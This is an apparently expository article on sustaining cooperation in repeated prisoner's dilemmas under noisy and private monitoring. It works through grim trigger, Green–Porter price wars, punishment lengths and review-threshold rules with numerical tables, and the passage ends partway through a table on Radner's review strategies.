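# Sustaining cooperation under imperfect private monitoring: reputation thresholds, punishment windows and the conditions for equilibrium

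## What are the game, the signals and the basic result on cooperation?

Repeated games are game theory's standard model of a long relationship. The same players meet every period, and each can base their choice on what happened before. Players who would cheat each other in a single meeting can therefore cooperate, because whoever cheats today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. The theory is simplest when all players see what the others do. It is much harder when each player sees only a noisy signal of the others' actions, and nobody else sees that signal.

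Suppose two partners own a small firm and work in different cities. Each month, each partner either works hard or coasts, and neither can watch the other. Each has only a rough indication of the other's effort, such as remarks from the other's clients, who sometimes complain about good work and praise bad work. A partner who coasts after every complaint will ruin the firm over unfounded complaints, but ignoring every complaint invites the other to coast. Other rules fall between these extremes, such as tolerating a certain number of complaints over a certain number of months, then not working hard for a while. The question is which of these rules are self-enforcing, so that they need no court or boss. A rule is self-enforcing if neither partner gains by departing from any part of it, including the instruction to punish, while the other follows it.

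### The stage game and the signals

The partners' monthly choice is a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs below follow the scale that Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) use to compare experiments in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + g and the cooperator gets −l, where g is the gain from defecting on a cooperator and l is the cooperator's loss. In the running example, g and l are both 0.6.

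| Player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −l = −0.6 |
| Defect | 1 + g = 1.6 | 0 |

In a single meeting, each player earns more by defecting, whether the partner cooperates (1.6 instead of 1) or defects (0 instead of −0.6), so both defect and earn 0.

The game repeats without a fixed end. If both partners knew the last period in advance, they would defect in it because they would have no future cooperation to lose. They would then also defect in the period before, and so on back to the first. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player puts on the next period relative to the present one. It can reflect impatience or the probability that the relationship continues for another period. The running example uses δ = 0.9, which, if read as a probability, means the partnership lasts ten periods on average.

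After each period a player sees a good or a bad signal about the partner. A cooperator produces a bad signal with probability ε, the false-alarm rate, and a defector with probability π, the detection rate. In the running example ε = 0.1 and π = 0.9. Even with these fairly good signals, a partner who cooperates for ten periods has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, chance of producing at least one bad signal.

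Players learn no more about their partner's choice from their own earnings than from the signal, because those earnings depend only on their own action and the signal. This is the usual approach, as described in Wolitzky (2024), *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, and the table lists the expected payoffs. For example, if a cooperator earns 1.2 after a good signal and −0.8 after a bad one, the average is 1 against a cooperator and −0.6 against a defector, as the table requires.

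### What counts as an equilibrium

A strategy specifies what a player will do after anything the player might have seen. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium when no player can earn more by switching to a different strategy while the others keep theirs. This condition doesn't require that players would want to follow their strategies in situations that never arise in equilibrium. It therefore allows a player to threaten something that would ruin both sides, as long as no one ever triggers the threat.

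Subgame-perfect equilibrium closes that gap. It requires the plans to be a Nash equilibrium from every point onward, including points that play reaches only after someone has deviated. This requirement applies only where the players agree on which point they have reached. When their signals are private they do not agree, so the requirement adds almost nothing to Nash equilibrium. For such games, *Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) proposed a criterion based on beliefs. In a sequential equilibrium, every decision is part of an optimal plan for the rest of the game, given what the player believes about how the game has gone so far. Players need such beliefs even at points that should never arise, and the beliefs must be consistent with the strategies.

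A player can depart from an infinite plan in infinitely many ways, but the one-shot deviation test requires checking only departures that last one period. A plan is optimal after every history if the player can never gain by departing from it for a single period and then returning to it. If a longer departure were profitable, it would still be profitable if the player ended it at some late date, because discounting makes the distant future worth almost nothing. The last move in this shortened departure is either profitable by itself or can be dropped without making the player worse off. Dropping moves one at a time must therefore end at a single profitable move. Ray, in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, traces the idea to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming. Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth, in *The One-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality*, extended it to sequential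 equilibrium, provided that beliefs meet a weak consistency condition.

### Grim trigger

Suppose for now that the partners see each other's choices perfectly. The best-known cooperative rule is grim trigger, under which each partner cooperates until somebody defects, then defects forever. The one-shot test needs two checks.

While nobody has defected, a player who keeps cooperating gets 1 + δ + δ² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 1 + g once and 0 ever after. Cooperating is at least as good when

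1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, that is, when δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

With g = 0.6, the critical value of δ is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. At δ = 0.9, cooperating yields 10, compared with 1.6 for defecting.

Under the rule, both players defect forever after a defection. A player who cooperated instead would lose l immediately without changing later play, so the punishment is self-enforcing too. The punishment is easy to enforce only because mutual defection is already an equilibrium of the single meeting and both players know that the punishment has begun.

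The bound is also necessary. A player can guarantee a payoff of at least 0 by always defecting, so no punishment is harsher than grim trigger's, and where grim trigger fails no other rule can sustain permanent mutual cooperation. The set of equilibria changes abruptly at the critical value. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma with a critical value of one half, where defecting in every period is the only equilibrium below one half and many others exist at one half.

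A finite punishment is usually enough to deter defection. Players can respond to a defection by defecting for T periods and then cooperating again. The defector gains g now and loses 1 in each of the next T periods, so the rule deters defection when δ + δ² + … + δᵀ ≥ g. With g = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, one period of punishment is enough. Less patient players need longer punishments. One period works for δ down to 0.6, two periods work down to about 0.42, and further lengthening only moves the limit toward 0.375. Under perfect observation, punishing for longer than necessary doesn't reduce payoffs, because nobody ever triggers the punishment.

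That last point assumes that keeping an unused threat has no cost. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026) instead assigns players a cost for every state in the machine that carries out their strategy. Grim trigger then fails at any positive cost, since a player does better by deleting the punishment state that play never visits. A rule that opens with N rounds of mutual defection and only then cooperates can survive, because it uses the punishment state. With the running example's payoffs, the highest cost per state at which this rule sustains cooperation is (N − 0.6)/(N(N + 1)), which peaks at about 0.23 when N = 2.

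### The folk theorem and what it leaves open

Cooperation under grim trigger is one case of the folk theorem, the general result that sufficiently patient players can sustain, in equilibrium, any average payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if they are a weighted average of the payoffs in the table, as when players alternate between outcomes. They are individually rational if each player gets more than their minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, the minimax payoff is 0.

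Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved a version in which players respond to any deviation by switching permanently to an equilibrium of the one-shot game. It covers all payoffs that give every player more than that equilibrium does. In the prisoner's dilemma, these are all the payoffs above the minimax, since the one-shot equilibrium and the minimax both give each player 0. The restriction to such punishments remains common, and *Test-then-Punish* (2026) adopts it for clarity before turning to imperfect monitoring.

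In other games the harshest punishment can hurt the punisher more than the target, so the punisher needs a reason to carry it out. One could threaten anyone who refuses to punish with a longer punishment, and anyone who refuses to carry out that one with a still longer one. These escalating threats can work if players are fully patient, but they eventually fail with discounting, because a very long punishment is hardly worse than a fairly long one. Fudenberg and Maskin solved the two-player case with a fixed term. After a deviation, both players minimax each other for a set number of periods and then return to the original path, and any departure during the term restarts it. With three or more players, they reward those who carried out the punishment, which requires payoffs varied enough to reward one player without rewarding all of them. Such selective rewards are impossible in a three-player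 game where everyone always receives the same payoff, and they show that no subgame-perfect equilibrium of that game has an average payoff below 1/4, although the minimax payoff is lower.

The theorem allows many outcomes and does not select among them. In the running example, both partners can cooperate forever and earn 1 each, or both can defect forever. One partner can also cooperate every month while the other cooperates only every second month, which gives the first an average near 0.2 and the second an average near 1.3. At δ = 0.9 this arrangement passes the one-shot test, with permanent defection as the threat. The exploited partner does badly but would do worse by deviating. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called the multiplicity "an embarrassment of riches", and they warn against inferring that people will cooperate wherever cooperation is an equilibrium.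 One reason for the warning is the loss l, which does not appear in the condition δ ≥ g/(1 + g) but matters to a player who doubts that the partner is following grim trigger.

### Who sees the signal

So far we have assumed perfect monitoring, in which every player sees every action. Two petrol stations facing each other across a road, with their prices posted on signs, nearly meet this condition.

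Under public monitoring, all players see the same signal, which may be noisy. Wolitzky uses Green and Porter's example, in which several firms each choose how much to produce and then all see one market price, which depends on total output and random swings in demand. The firms can't tell whether a low price means that somebody overproduced or only that demand was weak, but everyone knows that everyone saw it, so they can all begin a punishment in the same period.

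Under private monitoring, each player sees a signal that the others do not. In the standard example, which goes back to George Stigler, firms set prices in secret and each sees only its own sales. A firm whose sales collapse may suspect a rival of undercutting it, but an innocent rival does not know that anything happened. The two business partners are in the same position. When one has seen enough complaints to start punishing, the other does not know it, and the first must decide whether to begin a fight alone. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) attributes the mathematical difficulty of these games to this lack of common information. Folk theorems exist for noisy public signals and, under further conditions, for private ones.

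### Threshold, warning window and punishment length

A rule for tolerating and punishing bad signals has three settings, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

A player counts bad signals over a warning window of W periods and tolerates them until the window ends. If the count has reached the threshold k, the player withdraws cooperation for a punishment length of T periods. If the count is below k, it resets to zero and a new window opens.

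| Rule | k | W | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | forever |
| One-period punishment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A tolerant rule | 3 | 10 | 5 |

"Warning window" is a plain label for what papers usually call a review phase, or a count of tolerated bad signals. The player counts these signals silently and sends no warning. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, describes a "review strategy" as one in which a player pools information over a stretch of periods before deciding whether to reward or punish, and credits Radner (1985) with the result that such strategies suffice for a folk theorem. Wolitzky writes T for the length of the review, which is W in the notation above.

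Raising k makes a rule more lenient, but lengthening the window with k held fixed makes it stricter, because a faithful cooperator has more chances to collect false alarms. With ε = 0.1, a faithful cooperator reaches three bad signals about 7 percent of the time in a ten-period window and about 32 percent of the time in a twenty-period window. These probabilities don't depend on T, which determines how severe a punishment is once it has begun.

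### Two meanings of reputation

The threshold can also be a cut-off on a reputation score. "Reputation" has two meanings in this literature, which Mailath and Samuelson (2013) distinguish in *Reputations in Repeated Games*.

In one sense, a reputation is a belief about what type of player someone is. For example, suppose a firm chooses high or low effort while a succession of customers choose between a customised and a standard product. If everyone knows the firm's motives, a patient firm may end up with any average payoff from 1 to 2. If customers instead begin with a small suspicion that the firm is a type that always makes high effort, the outcomes near 1 disappear. This is because the firm could keep making high effort, and each customer who was surprised by it would raise the probability of that type, until customers bought the customised product. Reputation in this sense rules out equilibria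 that the folk theorem allows. It can also sustain cooperation in a long game with a known last period, where reasoning backward from the end would otherwise rule cooperation out.

In the other sense, a reputation is a record of conduct. A player of grim trigger could be said to keep a reputation for cooperating until the first defection, but as Mailath and Samuelson point out, this only names the equilibrium and adds nothing to the formal analysis. The record becomes a working part of the model when partners change and newcomers need some summary of what a stranger has done before. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) uses a very simple record, a label that is either good or bad. One rule updates a donor's label based on the donor's previous label, the recipient's label and whether the donor helped. Another determines whether the donor should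 help from the two labels alone, so players don't need a theory of each other's character.

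## What does noise cost when everyone sees the same signal?

When all players see the same signal, they can start and end a punishment together, so noise does not disrupt their coordination. Noise still lowers their payoffs, because bad signals arrive even when everybody cooperates and the players must punish anyway. If they waived punishment whenever they trusted each other, the threat of it would deter nobody.

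### Price wars without cheating

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members see only their own output and the noisy market price. The firms agree to restrict output and set a trigger price. If the price falls below the trigger, they all switch to their Cournot outputs, the larger quantities they would produce in equilibrium if they met only once. They produce these quantities for a fixed number of periods, whatever the price does, and then restrict output again.

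A firm that produces more than its share earns more today, but it also pushes the price down and makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium, the marginal profit from extra output balances the added risk of a war. No firm overproduces, so every war comes from weak demand. The firms know this but still fight, because if they ignored low prices, overproducing would carry no risk and each firm would do it. Like grim trigger's punishment, the war is self-enforcing because it only repeats the equilibrium of a single meeting.

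Green and Porter describe an industry with weekly prices, a 2.5 percent chance each week that the price falls below the trigger, and price wars that last ten weeks. The firms collude for 40 weeks on average between wars, so they have about one war a year and spend a fifth of all weeks at war.

In Green and Porter's model, sharp, temporary falls in prices are part of how a working cartel sustains itself. Economists had taken such price wars as a sign that a cartel was breaking down or that its members were fighting off an entrant, and some concluded that regulators could leave these markets alone. Green and Porter suggested American rail freight in the 1880s as a real case, and the numbers in their example are close to Porter's estimates for that industry. The history of other cartels gives the idea less support. Levenstein and Suslow's (2006) review found that price wars often grow out of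 bargaining problems when economic conditions change, so a price war alone is weak evidence that firms are following a trigger rule.

The trigger price and the length of the war partly substitute for each other. A lower trigger means fewer wars when no firm has overproduced, but it also makes overproducing less likely to start a war, so each war may have to last longer to deter it. The firms can also restrict output less, which makes overproducing less tempting. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, showed that a cartel which sets its trigger and war length optimally will generally do this too. It produces more in normal periods than would maximise joint profit, giving up some of that profit to make wars rarer or shorter. Its output never falls as demand becomes more variable or as the number of firms grows, and with very many firms it reaches the Cournot level, which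 is what the firms would produce without colluding.

### The cost of a false alarm

The loss from noise is easy to calculate in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two business partners both see one monthly result for the firm, good or bad, instead of getting separate complaints from clients. The result is bad with probability ε = 0.1 if both work hard and with probability π = 0.9 if one of them coasts.

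It helps to put all payoffs on a per-period scale by multiplying the discounted total by 1 − δ, so that earning 1 forever is worth 1. On this normalised scale, a single defection brings a gain of (1 − δ)g. It also raises the probability of a bad signal by π − ε. If a bad signal lowers the value of future play by x, defection does not pay as long as

(1 − δ)g ≤ δ(π − ε)x.

In the running example the left side is 0.06 and the right side is 0.72x, so x must be at least about 0.083.

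Now let v be the value of the relationship while both partners cooperate. They earn 1 today, and tomorrow the value is again v, less x if the signal was bad. This gives v = (1 − δ) + δ(v − εx), or v = 1 − δεx/(1 − δ). Inserting the smallest x that deters defection yields

v = 1 − εg/(π − ε).

With the running numbers, this is 1 − 0.06/0.8 = 0.925, so noise lowers the partners' payoffs by 7.5 percent relative to full cooperation. If they see each signal immediately, no rule that has both of them cooperate now and share every punishment can do better.

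The loss does not depend on the discount factor. More patient partners can deter defection with a smaller x, but they also give more weight to future false alarms, and the two effects cancel. Patience therefore makes cooperation possible but does not reduce the loss. The loss can also be written as g/(π/ε − 1), so it depends on the signal only through the ratio of detections to false alarms. A signal with ε = 0.01 and π = 0.09 has the same ratio as the running example and the same loss of 0.075. False alarms and detections are both a tenth as frequent, so each punishment has to be ten times as severe.

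### How long to punish

The value x has to come from actual play. Suppose that after each bad signal both partners defect for T periods, ignore the signals during that time, and then cooperate again. Punishment periods pay 0, so the value at the start of a punishment is δᵀv, and x = (1 − δᵀ)v. Solving for v gives

v = (1 − δ) / (1 − δ + δε(1 − δᵀ)),

which is Green and Porter's own formula with a profit of 1 for collusion and 0 for war. The rule deters defection when

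g ≤ δ(π − ε)(1 − δᵀ) / (1 − δ + δε(1 − δᵀ)).

| Punishment length T | Largest g the rule deters | Payoff v |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.917 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 0.854 |
| 5 | 2.15 | 0.731 |
| 10 | 2.96 | 0.630 |
| forever | 3.79 | 0.526 |

One period of punishment is enough to deter defection when g = 0.6, but at least two are needed when g = 0.8. Any longer punishment also deters defection, but the partners lose more cooperation at every false alarm. Grim trigger caused no extra loss when the partners could see each other's choices. Now it removes almost half the value of cooperation, because a false alarm ends cooperation for good after ten periods on average. False alarms are therefore a reason to keep punishment close to the minimum length that deters defection.

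One period of punishment gives a payoff of 0.917 rather than 0.925 because it is slightly harsher than necessary (x is 0.092, and 0.083 would be enough). The partners can reach 0.925 by using a lottery, whose outcome both see, to leave about one bad signal in ten unpunished. Grim trigger also gives 0.925 if the lottery starts permanent defection after only 9 percent of bad signals. The payoffs match because they depend on the expected loss from a bad signal, which can be the same for a mild punishment that is nearly always applied as for a severe one that rarely is.

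### Where to put the trigger

When the signal can only be good or bad, the partners have no trigger level to choose. Suppose instead that they see a monthly profit figure that follows a bell curve, and that its mean falls by two standard deviations when one of them coasts. They punish whenever profit is more than a chosen distance below its mean when neither coasts. With g = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, their options are:

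| Trigger, in standard deviations below the normal mean | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Shortest T that deters | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 2 | 0.787 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 2 | 0.963 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 15.9% | 6 | 0.994 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% | none | – |

Moving the trigger from two to three standard deviations triples the necessary punishment, but the partners are better off because they almost never have to impose it. At four standard deviations, coasting goes unpunished so often that even the threat of permanent defection would not deter it.

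The gain from a very low trigger depends on the bell curve, under which extremely bad results are much stronger evidence of coasting than moderately bad ones. The ratio of detections to false alarms rises from about 5 in the top row to about 118 in the three-standard-deviation row. If disasters were mostly bad luck, a trigger set off only by disasters would be a poor choice.

In some settings the false-alarm rate can be zero. *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring* (Kosenok, 2005) includes a two-firm case with a public price and bounded noise. When both firms restrict output, the price stays within r of 1/2, so a price below 1/2 − r means that somebody overproduced. If the firms punish only those prices, no price war starts by accident. Without noise, the firms can sustain the cartel output when δ is at least 9/17, and the same bound holds with noise as long as r is at most 1/32. When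 r is larger, a firm can overproduce a little and often escape notice, so the firms have to be more patient.

### Equilibrium as a set of promises

So far we have taken the form of the rule as given and adjusted its settings. The best possible rule might respond to long and complicated histories, so finding out what it achieves means searching through all strategies. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, reduced this search to a series of one-period problems.

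Their method relies on the fact that after any sequence of public signals, the players face the same infinite game they faced at the start. An equilibrium can therefore be described by what the players do today and the values they expect from tomorrow on after each possible signal. These continuation values must themselves be equilibrium values. A set of values is self-generating if every value in it can be produced by actions today and continuation values drawn from the same set, with nobody gaining by deviating today. Every value in a self-generating set is an equilibrium value, because each continuation value can be produced in the same way, in every later period.

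The one-period punishment gives a small example, the set containing only 0.917 and 0.826. The players get 0.917 by cooperating today and continuing with 0.917 after a good signal or 0.826 after a bad one. They get 0.826 by defecting today and continuing with 0.917 whatever the signal. Checking these two steps is enough to show that the rule is an equilibrium, without examining longer histories.

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti also found that some solutions have a "bang-bang" property. *Bang-bang rewards* (2005) quotes their result that any equilibrium value can be achieved with promises taken only from the extreme points of the set of equilibrium values. The softened version of grim trigger has this form because its only promised values are 0.925 and 0.

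Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti had earlier applied the approach to Green and Porter's cartel in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (1986). They showed that among equilibria that treat all firms alike, there is an optimal one that uses just two output levels and two sets of prices. One set determines when colluding firms start a war, and the other determines when warring firms stop. Green and Porter's fixed war length is thus a simplification, and firms can do at least as well by basing the end of the war on the price.

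### Punishing one player and rewarding another

Even the best of these symmetric rules has the 7.5 percent loss, because both partners suffer after a bad signal. If the value the suspect lost went to the other partner instead, the threat would be just as strong and no value would be lost overall.

This requires the signal to indicate who is the more likely culprit. A single result for the whole firm can't do that, since it is bad with probability 0.9 whichever partner coasts. The market price in Green and Porter's cartel has the same defect, because it depends only on total output. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) generalizes this observation. Its central condition is that there are action profiles (one action for each player) at which, for any two players, no deviation by one produces the same probabilities of public outcomes as a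 deviation by the other. Under this and some further conditions, the folk theorem holds despite the noise, except perhaps for payoffs on the edge of the set. The players can achieve the other payoffs in a perfect public equilibrium, where everyone conditions their actions only on the public signals and the strategies form a Nash equilibrium after every public history.

In *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2016) study firms that agree to tell each other about security breaches, though each is tempted to conceal its own. An outside monitor, such as a government agency or a research group, publishes a noisy good or bad rating for every firm. Concealment by one firm affects only that firm's rating, and the condition holds. In their two-firm example, a bad rating for one firm alone lowers that firm's future payoff and raises the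 other's, by equal amounts if the two firms are weighted equally. If both ratings are bad, neither payoff changes. The adjustments become smaller as the ratings become more accurate.

The two business partners could do the same with money. Suppose each partner has a separate public rating, with the same error rates as before, and a partner with a bad rating pays the other 0.75. Coasting gains 0.6 but raises the expected payment by 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so it no longer brings a net gain. Each partner expects to receive as much as they pay, so the average payoff is 1 instead of 0.925. If refusing to pay leads to permanent defection, paying is worthwhile for any δ above about 0.43.

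Some cartels appear to have worked this way. *Collusion Under Monitoring of Sales* studies firms that can see each other's sales but not each other's prices, as in the lysine and vitamin cartels. For a class of such markets, punishments that treat all firms alike cannot sustain collusion, but collusion is possible if firms that sell more than their quota compensate those that sell less. Cartel members could have made these payments by buying from each other. Demougin and Fishman, in *Efficient budget balancing cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, reach a similar conclusion for a version of Green and Porter's model in which each firm's product has its own price. In that version, side payments that sum to zero produce the efficient outcome under a technical assumption that Demougin and Fishman consider reasonable.

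Without money, the partners have to make the transfer through future play, for example by having the suspect work hard while the other coasts. In such a period the suspect gets 1.6 less than under mutual cooperation and the other gets only 0.6 more, so partners starting from exactly 1 each cannot shift value without losing some. They can avoid the loss if they aim for slightly less than 1 each and the shifts are small. More patient players need smaller shifts, as the necessary x falls from 0.083 at δ = 0.9 to 0.008 at δ = 0.99. The theorem therefore guarantees payoffs as close to full cooperation as one likes, but only for players who are patient enough.

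Songzi Du pointed out a mistake in the part of the proof that makes such lossless shifts possible. The *Erratum* gives a correct proof of the same statement. *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2010) later gave conditions for a folk theorem when players are unsure of the payoffs and of how signals depend on their actions.

### Why later information can help

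If the only public signal is the firm's overall result, the partners cannot shift value from a suspected partner to the other, but they can still reduce the loss by looking at the results less often. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) compares three changes that have the same effect under perfect monitoring: a lower interest rate, a shorter period between decisions, and a shorter delay before players receive the accumulated information. Under imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always makes more cooperation possible. When the interest rate is already low, shortening the period or the delay always makes less cooperation possible, so a longer delay helps.

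To see why, suppose an accountant reports the firm's monthly results only every second month, and the partners punish only if both results are bad. (The partners' earnings must arrive late too, or they would reveal the results.) If both partners work hard, two bad results occur with probability 0.01. If one partner coasts in one of the months, the probability rises to 0.09. To deter coasting, x must be about 0.93, so two bad results almost always lead to permanent defection. But false alarms are so rare that the payoff rises to about 0.96, and the loss falls to little more than half of what it was.

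The rule would fail if the partners saw each result immediately. After a good result in the first month, both would know that no punishment could follow, so both would coast in the second. The delay keeps them from knowing when they can coast without being punished.

Patience limits how long the partners can wait before deciding whether to punish. If they waited three months and punished only when all three results were bad, coasting in one month would raise the probability of punishment by just 0.008. Deterring it would take a loss of more than 10, on a scale where the whole relationship is worth at most 1.

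## How high can the threshold be, and how long the warning window?

The accountant's two-monthly report cut the loss from noise almost in half, but waiting for three bad months failed to deter coasting. A rule that pools evidence can therefore be too lenient or too slow. It can also be so strict that honest players gain little by staying honest. The running example is small enough to compute each of these limits exactly.

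### The review rule

We return to private signals, where clients complain about each partner only to the other, and consider one direction of the relationship. One partner, the observer, reviews the other with a threshold k and a window of W periods. Punishment is permanent here, so an excluded partner earns 0 from then on.

To keep the calculation simple, we assume that the observer follows the rule as written, although a real observer might prefer not to. We also assume that the partner never learns the score, and so has to decide in advance when to defect within a window.

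Let α be the false-exclusion probability, which is the chance that a partner who always cooperates still collects k or more bad signals in a window. Let A be the discounted sum of 1 per period over the window, so that A = 1 + δ + … + δᵂ⁻¹ = (1 − δᵂ)/(1 − δ). A faithful partner earns A during the window and survives it with probability 1 − α, so the relationship is worth

V = A + δᵂ(1 − α)V, which gives V = A/(1 − δᵂ(1 − α)).

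V is a discounted total rather than a per-period average. At δ = 0.9, cooperation that never ends is worth 10.

### Two ways to cheat a review

A partner might defect throughout the window. This gains g in every period, or gA in total, because the observer keeps cooperating until the window closes. It also raises the probability of exclusion from α to q, the chance that a constant defector collects at least k bad signals. Defecting throughout does not pay if

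gA ≤ (q − α)δᵂV.

A more careful partner might defect only once. The best time is the start of the window, since the gain then comes at once while the possible loss always waits until the end. The defection makes a bad signal more likely by π − ε, but that signal changes the outcome only if it is pivotal, meaning that the other W − 1 periods produce exactly k − 1 bad signals. With fewer, the partner survives anyway, and with more, the observer would have excluded the partner anyway. A single defection therefore does not pay if

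g ≤ (π − ε) × Pr(exactly k − 1 bad signals in W − 1 periods) × δᵂV.

The partner could also choose something in between, such as defecting in the first two or three periods. In the running example, every rule that passes both tests deters those plans too.

| k | W | False exclusion α | V | Defect throughout: gain / loss | Defect once: gain / loss | Works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 41.0% | 6.29 | 2.46 / 2.19 | 0.60 / 1.95 | no |
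| 2 | 5 | 8.1% | 8.95 | 2.46 / 4.85 | 0.60 / 1.23 | yes |
| 3 | 5 | 0.9% | 9.88 | 2.46 / 5.73 | 0.60 / 0.23 | no |
| 2 | 2 | 1.0% | 9.59 | 1.14 / 6.22 | 0.60 / 0.62 | yes |
| 2 | 7 | 15.0% | 8.79 | 3.13 / 3.58 | 0.60 / 1.19 | yes |
| 2 | 8 | 18.7% | 8.76 | 3.42 / 3.07 | 0.60 / 1.12 | no |

With a five-period window, k = 1 fails because it is so strict that it encourages defection. Even an honest partner has a 41 percent chance of exclusion at the end of each window, so partners have little future cooperation to lose and do better by defecting while the relationship lasts.

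With k = 3, the threshold deters constant defection but not a single defection, because two false alarms in the other four periods are unlikely (about 5 percent). The partner's best reply is to defect in the first period of every five-period window and cooperate in the other four, which yields 10.73, compared with 9.88 for honest play. Only k = 2 deters both constant defection and a single defection per window.

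### Limits on the window

A long window nearly always catches a constant defector, so q is close to 1. The first test then simplifies to

δᵂ(1 − α) ≥ g/(1 + g).

This is the grim-trigger condition with a whole window in place of a single period. The left side is the weight a faithful partner puts on the next window, reduced by the risk of not reaching it. The right side is the same critical value as before, 0.375. With k = 2, the left side is 0.407 for a seven-period window and 0.350 for an eight-period window, so the eight-period window fails the condition.

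A longer window makes cooperation harder to sustain here because it delays exclusion and gives honest partners more time to collect false alarms. Even if honest partners never produced a bad signal (α = 0), impatience alone would limit the window to nine periods, because the condition would become 0.9ᵂ ≥ 0.375.

The second test can rule out windows that are too short. With k = 2 and W = 2, a single defection can trigger punishment only if the other period brings a false alarm, which happens one time in ten. The expected loss from defecting is 0.62 against a gain of 0.60, so the rule only just deters defection. It is still the best of the workable rules for a faithful partner. Its value is 9.59, or 0.96 per period, the same as under the accountant's report, because both rules punish after two bad results out of two.

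A threshold of k = 1 works with windows of one to four periods, and k = 2 works with windows of two to seven. No window works for k = 3, because the expected loss from a single defection peaks at only 0.47, with a window of 11 periods. The tolerant rule listed earlier, with three bad signals in ten periods, therefore fails, and its five-period punishment weakens deterrence further because it is milder than permanent exclusion.

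### How the limits move

The next table changes one number of the running example at a time and lists the windows that pass both tests.

| Change to the running example | Windows that work with k = 2 | Windows that work with k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2–7 | none |
| δ = 0.85 | 4–5 | none |
| δ = 0.95 | 2–11 | 6–15 |
| g = 0.3 | 2–10 | 6–12 |
| g = 1 | 4–5 | none |
| ε = 0.05 | 4–8 | none |
| ε = 0.2 | 2–5 | 6–7 |

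Less patience, or a greater temptation to defect, narrows the range from both ends. At δ = 0.8, no window works with k = 2, so the partners can use only k = 1 with a window of one or two periods. More patience allows longer windows and higher thresholds.

More patient players may also need a more lenient rule. At δ = 0.95, the rule with k = 2 and W = 2 still deters defection, but its value per period falls to 0.92, from 0.96 at δ = 0.9. The value falls because a false exclusion loses more future payoff when players discount the future less. Switching to k = 3 and W = 6 brings the value back to 0.96.

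A lower false-alarm rate makes longer windows possible but rules out the shortest ones. When ε falls to 0.05, windows of two and three periods stop working with k = 2. An honest partner now rarely collects even one bad signal, so a partner who defects once is rarely in danger of reaching the threshold. Noisier signals put everyone nearer the threshold, and at ε = 0.2 a threshold of three becomes workable for the first time. If monitoring improves, the observer therefore can't assume that the old rule will produce better behaviour, because a threshold that suited noisy signals may now let partners defect without punishment.

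### When the partner can see the score

Suppose the partner also sees every complaint, with k = 2 and W = 5. If the first four periods bring no bad signal, a bad signal in the fifth cannot lead to exclusion, so the partner defects in that period. If two bad signals have already arrived, exclusion is certain and the partner defects for the rest of the window. In every other position, the partner still does better by cooperating. The partner defects in the last period of about 71 percent of windows, and the relationship is worth 9.60 to the partner instead of 8.95. Each defection leaves the observer with −0.6 instead of the 1 that cooperation would have given.

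This slackening doesn't raise the partner's chance of exclusion, because the partner slackens only once the review's outcome is settled. Lowering the threshold to one would remove the opportunity to defect at the end without added risk of exclusion, but with a five-period window it would again exclude too many honest partners.

### Radner's review strategies

*Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) showed that reviews can work well even when the person under review sees the score. In its main example, an agent chooses an effort level, which sets the probability that a project succeeds. The principal, who might be an employer, pays the agent but sees only whether the project succeeds. The agent dislikes risk and the principal does not mind it, so the efficient arrangement is a flat wage with high effort. If the two interacted only once, a flat wage would give the agent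 no reason to work.

In Radner's construction, the principal pays the flat wage throughout a review phase of R periods and then counts the successes. The agent passes if the count is no more than a margin B below the average number that efficient effort would produce. After a pass, a new review begins. After a fail, the two first play the inefficient equilibrium of a single meeting for M periods. R, B and M correspond to W, k and T, except that the principal counts good results.

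Reviews become more accurate as they get longer because luck averages out. The typical random variation in a count grows only with the square root of the number of periods. Radner lets the margin grow faster than that square root but more slowly than the number of periods. An honest agent's chance of failing then shrinks toward zero by Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its mean.

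The running example's false-alarm rate of 10 percent gives an idea of the scale. Take a margin of half the two-thirds power of the window length, which is one of the rules that Radner's condition allows:

| Periods in the window | Expected false alarms | Margin above that | Margin in standard deviations | Margin as a share of the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 10.8% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 5.3 | 5.0% |
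| 10,000 | 1,000 | 232 | 7.7 | 2.3% |

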